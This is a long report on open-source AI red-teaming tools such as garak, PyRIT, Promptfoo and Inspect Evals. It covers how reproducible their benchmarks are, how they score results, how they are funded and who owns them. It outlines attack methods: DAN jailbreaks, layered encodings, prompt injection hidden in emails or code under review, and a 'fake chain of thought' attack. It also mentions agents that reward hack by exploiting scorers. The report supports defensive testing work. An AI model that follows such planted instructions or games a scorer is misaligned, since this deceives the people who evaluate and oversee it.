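Chu and colleagues found 31 benchmark papers on prompt injection, jailbreaks and hallucination that appeared between 30 November 2022 and 1 November 2024. Of these, 27 had public repositories. They compared the 31 papers with 382 others on the same topics, which had 168 repositories.

The study measured code quality with Pylint, which checks Python code for errors and poor style, and Radon, which measures how complex and maintainable it is. For upkeep, it recorded how quickly the owners replied to issues, the number and frequency of their commits, and the date of the last one. Two doctoral researchers then separately tried to run the example scripts in each repository, with a limit of four hours. This took more than 220 hours in total, and the study counts the better of the two results.

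Chu and colleagues found that only 39% of the benchmarks (12 of 31 papers) ran without modification. The percentages for each topic imply that seven of the papers had no code to run. Of the other 24, half ran as supplied, nine ran after changes and three didn't run at all. Chu and colleagues write that 61% of the repositories "require modifications", but this figure wrongly includes the papers without code. The most common problems were mismatched library versions and file paths that didn't exist on the tester's computer.

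The benchmark repositories had more commits, and more frequent ones, than the other papers' repositories. However, neither maintenance nor Pylint scores correlated with citations. Chu and colleagues argue that academics get credit for new papers but very little for maintaining old code, which seems right.

I would not apply the 39% to garak or PyRIT. Both projects run automated tests on proposed changes, publish new versions and have several maintainers, while a research repository may have no one maintaining it after the paper is published. The study also doesn't measure ageing directly, because some faults, such as a file path that exists only on the author's laptop, were there from the first day. It found no significant improvement in newer benchmarks, but one of its four publication periods contained only two papers and another only three.

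The finding affects the libraries indirectly, because their developers reimplement attacks from this kind of code, and PyRIT downloads datasets from the original publishers, who may move or change them. Moving an attack into a maintained library makes it more likely to still run in two years. The library's tests can catch a crash, but they won't show whether the attack is still useful.

### How garak ranks its probes

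garak's maintainers can move an ageing probe to a lower priority tier instead of deleting it. The table follows garak's documentation, which counts a pass rate as low if it is under 40%. A Z-score compares the target with other models and is low if it is under −0.125.

| Tier | Name | How to treat the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Of concern | A low pass rate or a low Z-score may be a problem |
| 2 | Compete with state of the art | A low Z-score may be a problem |
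| 3 | Informational | Depends on what the product does |
| 9 | Unlisted | Usually safe to ignore: duplicated, deprecated, erratic or non-adversarial |

The developers assign tiers by judgement, not by a formula. A probe should rank higher if it reveals a security risk, if the weakness it tests for is harmful under common conditions, or if it tests resistance to adversarial prompts. For example, a probe for attacks on Jinja, a popular system for building web pages, is more useful than one for a system that nobody has used for decades.

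A module's tier is a poor guide to the tiers of its individual probes. The documentation puts the DAN and ANSI modules "generally" in Tier 1, but NVIDIA's list has the probe for raw ANSI codes in Tier 1, the one for escaped codes in Tier 3, and most of the DAN probes in Tier 9.

Tiers can change between releases. In version 0.12.0, Derczynski reset the tiers of the "Complete" leakreplay probes, which test whether a model can continue a passage from its training data. His one-line entry in the release notes doesn't include the old tiers, the new tiers, or a reason for the change.

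### How garak calculates reference scores

For the Z-score, garak's maintainers run the probes on a "bag" of models. According to garak's calibration guide, the bag should contain recent models in three size ranges, from 1 billion parameters to over 100 billion, with no more than two from any provider. The maintainers prefer models with open weights because these are easier to test. They also avoid changing the bag often, since each change makes scores harder to compare.

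For each pair of probe and detector, they calculate the bag's mean pass rate and standard deviation. The target's score is then:

Z = (target's pass rate − mean pass rate) ÷ standard deviation

A positive Z-score means the model did better than average. If all the models in the bag have the same score, the standard deviation is zero, so garak substitutes a small minimum to avoid dividing by zero. A new model may get a good Z-score because it is strong, or because the models in the bag are now old and comparatively weak.

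The guide describes a score below −1 as "much worse than average", but a score that low isn't possible on every probe. On the DAN 11.0 variants, a model that took on the role every time would get the lowest possible score, (0 − 0.405) ÷ 0.464, or −0.87.

The maintainers also revise the reference scores. Between 22 and 27 May 2025, the mean for the DAN 11.0 variants rose from 37.8% to 40.5%, which is consistent with adding one model that passed every attempt to the original 22. The score of an unchanged target with a 34% pass rate would have dropped from −0.08 (competitive) to −0.14 (low). The same revision gave 18 pairs their first reference scores. The file kept its name, "calibration-2025-05", so users have to note the date inside it to know which scores a report used.

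### Different scores for the same model

garak can also combine its results into one number from 1.0 to 5.0. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* explains the calculation. The program grades each pair's pass rate and Z-score from 1 (awful) to 5 (great) and keeps the lower grade. It then takes the harmonic mean of the grades in each of the top two tiers, which is the number of grades divided by the sum of their reciprocals. This gives low grades more influence than an ordinary average would. Tier 1 counts twice as much as Tier 2, and Tiers 3 and 9 don't count:

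score = (2 × Tier 1 mean + Tier 2 mean) ÷ 3

In this invented example, a chatbot has grades of 5, 4 and 4 in Tier 1 and 4 and 2 in Tier 2. The tier means are 3 ÷ (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 4.29 and 2 ÷ (1/4 + 1/2) = 2.67, so the score is 3.7. Each of the other rows shows the effect of one change to garak, with the chatbot unchanged.

| Change in the new release | Tier 1 grades | Tier 2 grades | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
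| None | 5, 4, 4 | 4, 2 | 3.7 |
| New Tier 1 probe, which the chatbot handles badly | 5, 4, 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 3.1 |
| Stricter detector lowers one grade | 5, 4, 3 | 4, 2 | 3.4 |
| Weakest Tier 2 probe moves to Tier 3 | 5, 4, 4 | 4 | 4.2 |

The chatbot gets its best score when its worst result moves to a tier that the calculation ignores.

Detector changes like the one in the table are common. In one release, garak's developers changed how they detect decoded text to reduce false positives, and in another they changed the list of refusal phrases. The maintainers therefore warn users to compare combined scores only between runs with the same version and configuration. New versions come often. Derczynski and colleagues published eight in 2024, not counting quick reissues.

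To compare two runs, a user should therefore record:

- the garak version, the full list of probes and detectors, and any transforms
- the number of replies per prompt, the score that counts as a hit and the random seed, all of which are settings in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration*
- the date of the reference scores
- the exact version of the target and of any judge model, with their instructions and temperature
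- the full log of replies, so that somebody can score them again with a newer detector

garak prints a checksum with the combined score. If two checksums differ, the scores are definitely not comparable, but matching checksums don't guarantee that they are. In his proposal for the score, Derczynski, posting as leondz (2025), in *reporting*, listed outside services as one influence and added "who knows" about what happens there.

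A team upgrading garak can run the old and new versions on the same unchanged target. Any difference in scores beyond random variation between runs then comes from the tool, and the team can start a new series of scores with the new version.

### Backlogs and quiet projects

All this maintenance competes with adding new attacks. garak had 273 open issues and pull requests on GitHub in March 2024 and 351 in May 2025, an increase of 29%. Some of the issues are Derczynski's own to-do items. Over the same period, the project's audience, measured by GitHub stars, grew much faster, from 736 to 4,420.

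Later counts will be harder to interpret because, in version 0.12.0, the maintainers added a program that closes inactive issues and pull requests, except those with labels such as "high priority". This clears away abandoned proposals, but it can also close a report of a real fault that nobody has had time to fix. A falling count could mean faster repairs or just more automatic closures.

A long gap between commits is more worrying for a tool that connects to changing services than for a benchmark. On 9 November 2026, Agent Security Index listed commits to garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo from the previous few days. It listed none since February for FuzzyAI, which searches for jailbreaks by sending many varied prompts, and none since December 2025 for promptmap, a scanner for prompt injection. Either tool may still work, but users should test its connectors before relying on a result. The benchmark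 AgentDojo was last changed in June, but benchmarks are supposed to stay fixed.

### Should old probes stay?

Resistance to an old attack can disappear. A company may retrain a model for a new task and weaken its refusals without noticing, or switch to a cheaper model whose developer never trained it to resist DAN. An old probe can catch either problem. The May 2025 results support keeping old probes, since an attack that many people would consider obsolete still worked on a large share of the models.

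Keeping old probes mostly adds run time. If garak's 15 encoding probes each need 840 replies, like the example on its front page, they need 12,600 in total. The documentation generally puts encoding in Tier 3, which doesn't count towards the combined score. Three replies per prompt, as in NVIDIA's sample configuration, would reduce the total to 3,780, which would still be enough to notice a large drop in resistance.

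A bigger problem is that old probes can make a model look safer than it is. If a library has 50 probes that every current model passes and 10 whose attacks succeed half the time, the average pass rate is 92%, which hides the weakness to the attacks that matter. Unlike a raw average, garak's combined score limits this effect. A perfect result on a probe that every model passes has a Z-score of zero, which presumably earns a middling grade of 3, and garak keeps the lower of the two grades it combines.

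Maintainers should probably keep old probes in a separate regression set, leave them out of any average and report only the failures. They could delete exact duplicates and probes that nobody can repair. Before they retire an attack because every model resists it, they should reword it and test again, since the models may only have learned to recognise the old wording.

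## How Inspect Evals limited contributions as its collection grew

The maintainers of Inspect Evals stopped accepting most outside code because reviewing new tests competed with repairing old ones. The project is a shared collection of evaluations, each combining a set of tasks with a method of scoring a model's answers. It is much broader than garak or PyRIT, with evaluations on subjects such as school mathematics and aviation regulations. It also covers safeguards and cybersecurity, with tests for jailbreaks, prompt injection against agents and hacking skills. Its maintainers have written in unusual detail about their problems of scale.

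The UK AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, built Inspect Evals with the London organisation Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. The collection runs on Inspect AI, a testing framework that the institute released in May 2024.

| Date | Size | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | A handful | The collection started as a set of examples for Inspect AI |
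| 13 November 2024 | Dozens | The institute announced it publicly and asked for contributions |
| January 2025 | Not stated | Arcadia Impact began managing it under contract to the institute |
| July 2025 | Over 70 | The maintainers presented a paper on their first eight months |
| September 2025 | Over 90 | Arcadia Impact asked donors for emergency funding |
| 8 May 2026 | Over 120 | The maintainers stopped accepting code for new evaluations and opened the Register |
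| By 25 September 2026 | Not stated | They accepted pull requests only from pre-approved contributors |

The original aim of Inspect Evals was to bring code together. JJ Allaire complained in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, the institute's launch post, that organisations each wrote their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left nobody to review it. More than a dozen users had already contributed evaluations by then.

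### Volunteers in cohorts

According to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025), Arcadia Impact grew the collection by recruiting volunteers into five-week cohorts, each with one technical project manager and five to ten engineers. The volunteers mostly rewrote published evaluations to run on Inspect AI.

After a week of introduction, each volunteer wrote a plan that covered the evaluation's scope, its scoring and how to check the result. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before coding began, to catch any misreading of the original paper. The volunteer then submitted a draft pull request, which the same two people reviewed, and finally a complete version with test results. Volunteers also worked in pairs to run each other's code on part of the data. This moved some of the reviewing from the maintainers to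 the volunteers.

Outside contributors could pick a task from the project's public list. The maintainers preferred evaluations that were well cited, hard for current models and from a known laboratory or academic group. They generally turned down tests that one person had designed and nobody else had published or used. Someone with a new jailbreak would therefore have been more likely to get it accepted by garak than by Inspect Evals.

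Abbas and colleagues conclude that cohorts let a project accept more contributions without lowering quality. That is plausible, but they don't compare the cohorts' work with that of individual contributors or say how many volunteers stayed to maintain their contributions.

### Checking against published results

Unlike reviewers of a new probe, reviewers at Inspect Evals usually had a published score to compare with. Contributors ran leading models on some of the questions and had to get within 5% of the original result. Larger differences were "fairly common", and someone then had to find the cause. Most arose because papers had left out details such as the temperature or the exact model version.

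Cost limited how well this check could work. Contributors were supposed to use the whole dataset where feasible, but often tested a random 10–20% of it or stopped at $100. If a model's true score is 50% and a contributor tests 100 questions, a correct implementation's score will be off by more than five percentage points over a quarter of the time, just by chance. Keeping that error within five points 95% of the time takes about 385 questions.

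The budget later shrank. *AGENTS.md*, Inspect Evals' instructions for coding agents, dates from late 2025 or after, judging by the models it lists. It recommends testing three models and spending up to $5 on each, and it requires at least 20 questions. With 20 questions and a true score of 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points, so the test can reveal a badly broken implementation but can't confirm that a score matches the paper's.

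A matching score can also hide faults, so the maintainers required people to read the logs. An agent may fail every task because a tool is broken, which makes the model look less capable than it is. It may also get a good score by exploiting the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Abbas and colleagues report that buggy original code and incomplete papers were persistent problems, but they do not say how many evaluations failed to reproduce.

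They also wanted a shared database of trusted results, so that organisations would not all pay to run the same tests. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) has since introduced a common format for results and a growing public dataset.

### How often to repeat a test

To decide how many repeats of each question are worth paying for, Abbas and colleagues recommend a pilot in which the model answers 100 random questions ten times each. The tester then calculates two variances: how much the answers to a single question vary, on average, and how much the average scores vary from one question to another. With *K* repeats, further runs add little once:

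variance within questions ÷ *K* ≪ variance between questions

The symbol ≪ means "is much smaller than". If the tester uses *N* questions, the standard error of the overall score is:

√((variance between questions + variance within questions ÷ *K*) ÷ *N*)

Suppose the variance is 0.10 within questions and 0.15 between them. With 100 questions, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points for one run, 4.1 for five and 4.0 for ten. Asking 200 questions once reduces it to 3.5 points and requires only 200 answers, compared with 500 for asking 100 questions five times.

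This advice assumes that the questions are a sample from a larger set. If a tester only wants to know how reliably a chatbot resists 100 particular prompts, the variance between prompts doesn't matter, and ten runs would cut the standard error from 3.2 points to 1.0. garak's default of ten replies per prompt suits this purpose better than estimating how a model would do on attacks in general.

To compare two models, Abbas and colleagues recommend looking at the difference on each question instead of only comparing the two averages. The same method works for two versions of a chatbot. Suppose the old version resists 50 of 100 attacks and the new one resists 60. Both resist the same 45, the new version alone resists another 15, and the old version alone resists another 5. If the tester treats the two scores as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −4 to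 24 points, so there may have been no improvement. Using the difference on each attack gives an interval of about 1 to 19 points, which is reasonable evidence that the new version is better.

### Why the queue grew

The UK institute paid for development and maintenance, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, supported the cohorts. By autumn 2025 this money no longer covered the work. Arcadia Impact had asked the institute to pay for three full-time staff instead of 1.5. The new contract, worth £53,000 for September to November, paid for only 1.2, partly because it now had to include value-added tax.

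The maintainers aimed to respond to pull requests and bug reports within three days. They estimated from past data that meeting this target more than 80% of the time would take at least 68 hours of engineering time, but they expected to have less than 45. These figures are presumably weekly, since 1.2 full-time staff work about 45 hours a week.

Arcadia Impact asked for $50,000 through Manifund, a funding site, and got it from several donors. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, argued that a large funder should be giving the project hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. The grant was meant to last only until the end of November.

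A collection can outgrow its team even if submissions don't increase. In an invented example, a team has 140 hours a month and receives 15 submissions in that time. Each submission takes six hours to review, and every evaluation already in the collection needs half an hour of upkeep a month.

| Evaluations in the collection | Hours of upkeep | Hours left for review | Reviews possible | Growth of the queue |
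|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 120 | 20 | None |
| 100 | 50 | 90 | 15 | None, but no spare time |
| 160 | 80 | 60 | 10 | 5 a month |

With 160 evaluations in the collection, 30 submissions would be waiting after six months, and a new one would wait about three months. Each accepted submission makes the backlog slightly worse because it adds upkeep. Coding agents can also worsen it if they help people write submissions faster than the team can check them.

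The maintainers of Inspect Evals tried hiring more people, spending less time on each review, accepting fewer submissions and making somebody else responsible for upkeep.

The maintainers used coding agents to save time on reviews. Before the Register opened, Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* required each new evaluation to come with a report on code quality, a report on whether the test measured what its name implied, and an analysis of the logs for each model. The maintainers recommended having agents write these, because writing them by hand was "quite a lot of work". A human maintainer then reviewed the code. The process could be quick. In *fit testing ai benchmarking*, Declan, a former iOS engineer, describes adding a test of moral reasoning within three weeks in early 2026, on his first project with a coding agent.

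Even with central review, users did not fully trust the implementations. In September 2025, six staff members from the UK institute and two from its American counterpart, CAISI, gave Arcadia Impact detailed feedback, which included that users were running their own quality checks. Some evaluations crashed. Others had badly configured tools or missed reward hacking, without any sign of a problem. Some evaluations also stopped working when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, released version 4.0.0 of its software.

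### How the Register works

Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives two reasons for the change in May 2026. Keeping everything in one package caused conflicts between evaluations that needed different versions of the same software, and thoroughly checking every submission created too much work for contributors. The maintainers compare their situation to that of Helm, a tool for installing software on clusters of servers. Helm's developers also started with one shared repository and later replaced it with a catalogue of packages that other people host.

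Under the new system, the author keeps the evaluation in their own public GitHub repository. The code must be installable as a Python project, use Inspect AI and mark each task in the standard way. The author then writes a short file for the Register with the evaluation's title, description, task names and repository address.

The file also names one commit by its full 40-character identifier, so the Register still points to that version if the author later changes the code. To update the entry, somebody has to submit the new identifier, which triggers another review.

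A program then checks the submission. If it passes, Anthropic's Claude model reviews the code. The table follows the Inspect Evals submission guide.

| What the check covers | Who checks | Result of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The file is valid, the repository and commit exist, and no other entry uses the name | Program | Blocks the entry, with no exceptions |
| Each task exists and has a dataset and a scorer | Claude | Blocks the entry unless a maintainer overrules it |
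| The description matches the code | Claude | Blocks the entry unless a maintainer overrules it |
| The code doesn't steal passwords, mine cryptocurrency or run unsafe commands | Claude | Blocks the entry unless a maintainer overrules it |
| Similar evaluations already exist | Claude | Gives a warning |
| The evaluation follows the guidelines on validity and scoring | Planned ratings | Informs users only |

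A human reviewer contacts the evaluation's listed maintainers and merges the entry. The Register then generates a page with commands for copying the repository at the chosen commit, installing it and running the tests.

An evaluation can pass all the blocking checks and still produce wrong results. For example, Claude confirms that a task has a scorer, but the scorer could still count refusals as successful attacks. The maintainers called the checks "fairly minimal" and said they might later set a basic standard for entry.

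### Why outside fixes stopped too

In late May 2026, Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* still invited anyone to fix the evaluations that remained in the main collection. Contributors could use coding agents, but a human had to review and test the code. The maintainers also asked people to write their own replies to reviewers, because they didn't want to discuss the code with an unlabelled AI.

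By 25 September, the maintainers were accepting pull requests only from pre-approved contributors, according to the description of the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026). Everyone else could report a problem and upload run logs that demonstrated it. The description doesn't explain why the policy changed or how to get approval.

The most likely reason is that reviewing a stranger's fix had become more work than writing one. A maintainer can see the fault in a log, and the maintainers already had instructions for a coding agent to repair a failing test and submit the change. They would still have to check the agent's work, but they wouldn't have to explain the project's standards to a newcomer. This is a sensible way to save time if the maintainers act on the reports, but a user who has already fixed a fault has to wait for someone else to fix it again.

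The new policy leaves it somewhat unclear how to submit to the Register. The submission guide tells authors to open a pull request, but the background page tells them to open an issue. Authors without approval presumably have to open an issue.

The project's management had also changed. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains Inspect Evals, and the September description mentions Arcadia Impact only as an early contributor. Earlier in 2026, Jay Bailey, the technical lead, had written in a reply to Declan that a restructuring was under way. The institute is still listed as the author, and the package's code is in a British government account on GitHub. The description of UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, still lists no funder for the work. Development has continued, with the version number rising from 0.22 to 0.30 in two months.

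### Central review or a register?

A register should be faster because most of its checks are automatic, and an author can correct a mistake and run the program again without waiting for a person. But the maintainers haven't published waiting times for either system, so it's unclear how much faster it is.

Central review is better for correctness because somebody compares the results with published ones and reads the logs, but feedback from 2025 shows that it still missed serious faults. Abbas and colleagues also warn that a mistake in a central collection can spread to everyone who uses it. The risk is real because CAISI based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on the copy in Inspect Evals. With a register, different groups may write their own versions of a test and discover that their results disagree. But this only helps if someone compares the results, and writing separate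 versions brings back the duplicated work that the collection was supposed to end.

Security is the strongest argument for central review. Running a registered evaluation means installing a stranger's code, often on a computer that holds API keys for paid model services. Fixing the commit prevents the author from swapping in malicious code after the review, but it doesn't fix the other software that the evaluation downloads or a dataset stored elsewhere. The background page requires authors to pin such outside files to a fixed version, but the submission guide doesn't list this requirement. An attacker could also hide instructions to Claude in the code under review, the kind of indirect prompt injection that these libraries test for. It is safer to run registered evaluations in an isolated environment, using an API key with a low spending limit.

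The systems also differ in who repairs a broken evaluation. In the central collection, the maintainers do it, and users only have to install the new release. In the Register, the author has to fix the code and somebody has to update the entry. This works well while the author is interested, and a repair to one evaluation can't break another. But many researchers stop maintaining their code soon after publishing a paper, and the Register would then keep pointing to a version that no longer runs. In its 2025 funding request, Arcadia Impact had argued that Inspect Evals saved people from using unmaintained research code in individual repositories. The Register sends users of new evaluations back to such repositories, although it specifies which version to use and gives instructions.

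A register would suit large agent tests better than static probes. An agent test with its own simulated email system, for example, needs particular software and has an author who understands it. A static garak probe rarely causes software conflicts, and users want to run dozens of probes with one command, so installing each from a separate repository would take more effort than reviewing it once. Inspect Evals keeps the evaluations it accepted before May 2026 in its central package and requires only new ones to go through the Register.

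## How companies use, fund and own the libraries

Inspect Evals has depended on short contracts and emergency donations. NVIDIA runs garak, Microsoft runs PyRIT and OpenAI runs Promptfoo, so these libraries have much richer backers. The owners also decide what happens to code that outsiders contribute. Other companies can use that code without contributing anything in return, and many probably do.

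### Testing your own systems

A company can download garak and test its chatbot without telling anyone. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), which the software company Red Hat published in September, is a guide to running such a test. Aracan imagines a reader who has just launched an internal chatbot built on an open-weight model and whose security team asks whether anyone has tried to jailbreak it. The reader wants to test it on hardware they already own, so Aracan introduces garak and a first prompt injection probe.

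The guide is not evidence that Red Hat scans its own systems. Red Hat also has a commercial reason to publish it, since it sells the Red Hat AI platform and another AI product it developed with NVIDIA. The best-documented internal use is still Microsoft's exercise on a Copilot product, but Microsoft owns the library it used.

The Apache 2.0 and MIT licenses don't require users to report bugs or share new probes, and a company that finds a security flaw in its own chatbot has little reason to publish the details. A guide like Aracan's can still help garak by bringing in users, some of whom will report faults, like the person who found and fixed the error in the PAIR probe. It is unclear whether Red Hat's engineers also contribute code.

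### Building a product on a library

In April 2025, Microsoft added PyRIT to Azure AI Foundry, its platform for developing AI applications, through its AI Red Teaming Agent. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) explains that customers point the agent at a model or application and choose easy, moderate or difficult attacks. Experts can pick individual PyRIT techniques, such as reversing the characters in a request, or combine them, for example by applying Base64 and then ROT13. Microsoft supplies both a model fine-tuned to simulate an attacker and the Risk and Safety Evaluators that score the replies. The customer gets a report with attack success rates.

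The preview used only single-turn attacks to scan for harmful content, although PyRIT already had the multi-turn attack Crescendo. The attack techniques came from the free library, and Microsoft charged customers for using the evaluators that judged the replies. The one customer quoted in the announcement, the consultancy Accenture, was only "looking into" using the agent.

The clearest benefit to PyRIT is the work of Microsoft employees, who wrote many of the changes to the library around that time. Microsoft has a good reason to keep paying them because its product relies on PyRIT. The company did not announce a public release of the fine-tuned attacker or promise to contribute improvements from the product back to PyRIT.

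Microsoft's GenAIScript, a tool for writing scripts that use language models, can also run Promptfoo's red-team tests. According to Microsoft's documentation, GenAIScript turns off Promptfoo's hosted test generation by default. As a result, users send less information to Promptfoo's servers but lose the tests that run only there.

### Selling services around a library

Promptfoo follows the open-core model. Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* lists a free Community plan with all the evaluation features, connectors for every supported provider, and red teaming with up to 10,000 probes a month. Enterprise customers can buy a higher limit, shared dashboards, continuous monitoring and priority support. A third plan lets customers run the software entirely on their own infrastructure.

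Promptfoo's price list counts each request to the target as a "probe", while garak uses the word for a packaged test. In the example on garak's front page, one encoding probe produced 840 replies, so it would count as 840 probes under Promptfoo's pricing. Promptfoo's free allowance would cover eleven runs of that size.

A team that tests its chatbot with 250 conversations of five turns each would use 1,250 requests per scan, so it could run eight scans a month for free. That is enough for a weekly check, but scanning on 20 working days a month would take 25,000 requests and require a paid plan.

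Promptfoo says it limits use because some tests need a model to write attacks and grade replies, which costs money. The limit presumably also served to move heavy users onto paid plans, because it applied even when Promptfoo paid little or nothing for models. In January 2026, Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference* stated that the limit covered people who used their own OpenAI account or ran a model on their own computer.

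Open core contributed more visibly to the shared code than the other two ways of using a library. Promptfoo's staff wrote connectors that anyone could use, many of them for competing model providers. According to its release notes, the project added support for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Amazon's Nova 2 and a voice agent from xAI between November 2025 and January 2026.

Sacra, an investment research company, argues that customers also improve the attacks, because the developers turn failures they see in real use into new plugins for everyone. This is plausible, but Sacra gives no examples or counts. The developers could not find these failures from Promptfoo's routine usage data alone, because it records which plugins people run but not the prompts or replies. They would have to learn about new attacks from bug reports, customer work or the hosted service.

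Free tools limit which features a company can charge for. Sacra's *Garak Pressures Promptfoo's Free Tier* argues that because garak offers basic scanning at no cost, Promptfoo has to earn its money from team features and managed operation. This should encourage Promptfoo's owner to keep the basic scanner free, at least while garak remains a good alternative.

### Why companies keep attacks private

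A security company may keep an attack out of a public library for several reasons. An attack is usually worth more to a tester before it is public, because once it is published, model developers can train against it and a company that sold it as part of a service loses an advantage. The company may also be protecting a customer whose product is still vulnerable, and some attacks are dangerous to publish.

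OpenAI gave the last of these reasons for withholding GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models. According to *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI trained GPT-Red by having it attack a group of defending models with prompt injections, such as instructions hidden in an email or web page. GPT-Red gets a reward when an attack works, and the defenders get one when they resist. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI used it to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to such attacks.

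According to Constantin, GPT-Red also produced a type of attack that was new to OpenAI's researchers, who named it "fake chain of thought". The attacker inserts a false note that the target apparently treats as part of its own reasoning. OpenAI described the attack publicly, which gave library developers something to work from, but it kept GPT-Red to itself. Those developers would struggle to build an equivalent, since the training used some of OpenAI's largest computing runs ever, according to the company. By contrast, the attacker in garak's first adaptive probe was a fine-tuned GPT-2.

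The danger is a credible reason to keep GPT-Red private, since anyone who had it could use it against other companies' products. But OpenAI also benefits from having an attacker that its competitors lack, and outsiders can't check how good it is. Some collections, including 0DIN's jailbreak packs and Giskard's commercial scanner, clearly stay outside the shared libraries. There is much less evidence that private attacks find more weaknesses than public ones, because nobody seems to have compared them on the same targets.

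### Who decides what goes into each library

The written rules give outsiders very little formal power.

| Project | Who accepts changes | Who controls the repository | Outsiders' vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | The maintainers | NVIDIA | Not confirmed |
| PyRIT | Members of Microsoft's AI Red Team | Microsoft | None on accepting changes |
| Promptfoo | Not confirmed | OpenAI, through Promptfoo | No governance file found in June 2026 |

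PyRIT's rule comes from Microsoft's contributor guide. How an outsider could become a maintainer of garak, or challenge a decision there, is unclear.

The June 2026 Ecosyste.ms record for Promptfoo lists a code owners file, which assigns parts of the code to particular reviewers. Its automatic check found no governance file, list of maintainers or contributor licence agreement (a contract in which contributors give the project's owner extra rights to their code), though these could exist somewhere the check doesn't look. Even without such an agreement, the MIT licence lets OpenAI use contributors' code in a closed product if it keeps the copyright notice.

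People who fork a library may have to rename it, because the Apache 2.0 license excludes the owner's trademarks and the MIT license doesn't mention them. OpenAI presumably acquired Promptfoo's name when it bought the company. It is less clear who controls garak's name, since NVIDIA runs the project but an unrelated company called Garak already sells scanning built on it.

### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

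On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo and would build its technology into Frontier, a platform launched a month earlier for companies that use AI agents as "coworkers". Agents on Frontier can work with customer records and other internal systems, so a successful prompt injection could do real damage. OpenAI planned to make security tests a standard part of the platform, along with records that companies can show to auditors.

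OpenAI and Promptfoo did not disclose the price of the acquisition. Promptfoo had raised $23.4 million, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo* gives $23.6 million, but the lower figure matches the two known funding rounds, of $5 million and $18.4 million. Sacra puts Promptfoo's value at about $85.5 million after the second round, in July 2025.

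The usage figures differ much more. Webster and D'Angelo claimed in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, that 130,000 used it each month, and that teams at over 25% of Fortune 500 companies relied on it, which would be at least 125 companies. The Next Web reported more than 125,000 developers and just over 30 Fortune 500 companies.

The Next Web's figures are from July 2025, eight months earlier, and the 30 companies it reported were using the paid enterprise platform. The founders' 25% probably includes companies where a single team uses the free version. Both sets of figures could therefore be right, but they come from Promptfoo, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked them.

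The founders promised that Promptfoo would remain open source and work with "any AI model or application", and that they would continue to support many providers. In its announcement, OpenAI promised to keep building the open-source project but didn't mention the project's licence or competing models. According to The Next Web, OpenAI pledged in a separate post on X to keep the current licence. The founders thanked past contributors but made no specific promise about accepting future pull requests.

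### Can OpenAI own a test of its rivals' models?

As Promptfoo's owner, OpenAI could favour its own models. According to The Next Web, developers adopted Promptfoo because it seemed to belong to the community rather than to one vendor. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* argues that the problem is trust rather than compatibility, since the tool still works with competing models. A company that uses models from several developers may prefer a testing tool whose owner doesn't sell any of them. This is a reasonable prediction, but Sacra names no customer that has left for this reason.

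OpenAI could gain an advantage without breaking any connectors. It could have its engineers focus on attacks that work best against rivals' models, or train its own models against Promptfoo's hosted attacks, which competitors can't download and study. There is no public evidence that it has done either, but users would find both hard to detect.

The data that users send is a more immediate concern. Promptfoo's front page advertises that ordinary evaluations run locally, but red teaming works differently. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, in a version from October 2026, explains what happens on a default run:

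- The user's computer sends the attacks to the target.
- If the user has no OpenAI key or ChatGPT login available, Promptfoo's servers write the attacks and grade the replies. They receive a description of the application, the user's email address, the prompts and the target's replies.
- If the user has set an OpenAI key, most of this work goes through their OpenAI account instead.

Since the sale, both routes send data to OpenAI or a company it owns. If a competing developer tests an unreleased chatbot with the default settings, that data would include the chatbot's replies to a set of attacks. Privacy terms may forbid OpenAI from using the replies to study a competitor, but the competitor would have to trust OpenAI to follow those terms.

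Users can avoid much of this by choosing a different grader, such as the Anthropic model in Promptfoo's own example. They can also turn off remote generation, but Promptfoo warns that this doesn't guarantee isolation because telemetry and some other features still send data. To keep all data off Promptfoo's servers, a company has to either configure several settings and avoid the plugins that need hosted models, or pay for the on-premise version.

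Promptfoo's founders replied that OpenAI would give them more resources and access to research on how models work, and that they would keep supporting other providers. This addresses the fear that Promptfoo might stop working with Claude or Gemini, but not the conflict of interest, because they announced no independent oversight and no separation between customers' test data and OpenAI's model developers.

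NVIDIA and Microsoft have the same conflict, since both develop language models and own libraries that people use to test other companies' models. Promptfoo's case is more serious because its owner, OpenAI, is one of the largest model developers and because more of Promptfoo's testing runs on servers that OpenAI controls.

### What has happened since the sale

The deal seems to have closed quickly. By 16 March, a week after the announcement, Promptfoo stated on its front page that it had joined OpenAI. The table compares the March promises with the public record up to November 2026.

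| Promise | Who made it | Record since |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo stays open source | The founders | Still under MIT on 9 November |
| It keeps its current licence | OpenAI, on X | Still under MIT on 9 November |
| OpenAI keeps building the open-source project | OpenAI | Version 0.125.1 released on 25 October |
| It supports many providers | The founders | Instructions for Anthropic's models in May, and an example using one in October |
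| Existing customers keep their service | The founders and OpenAI | Not confirmed |

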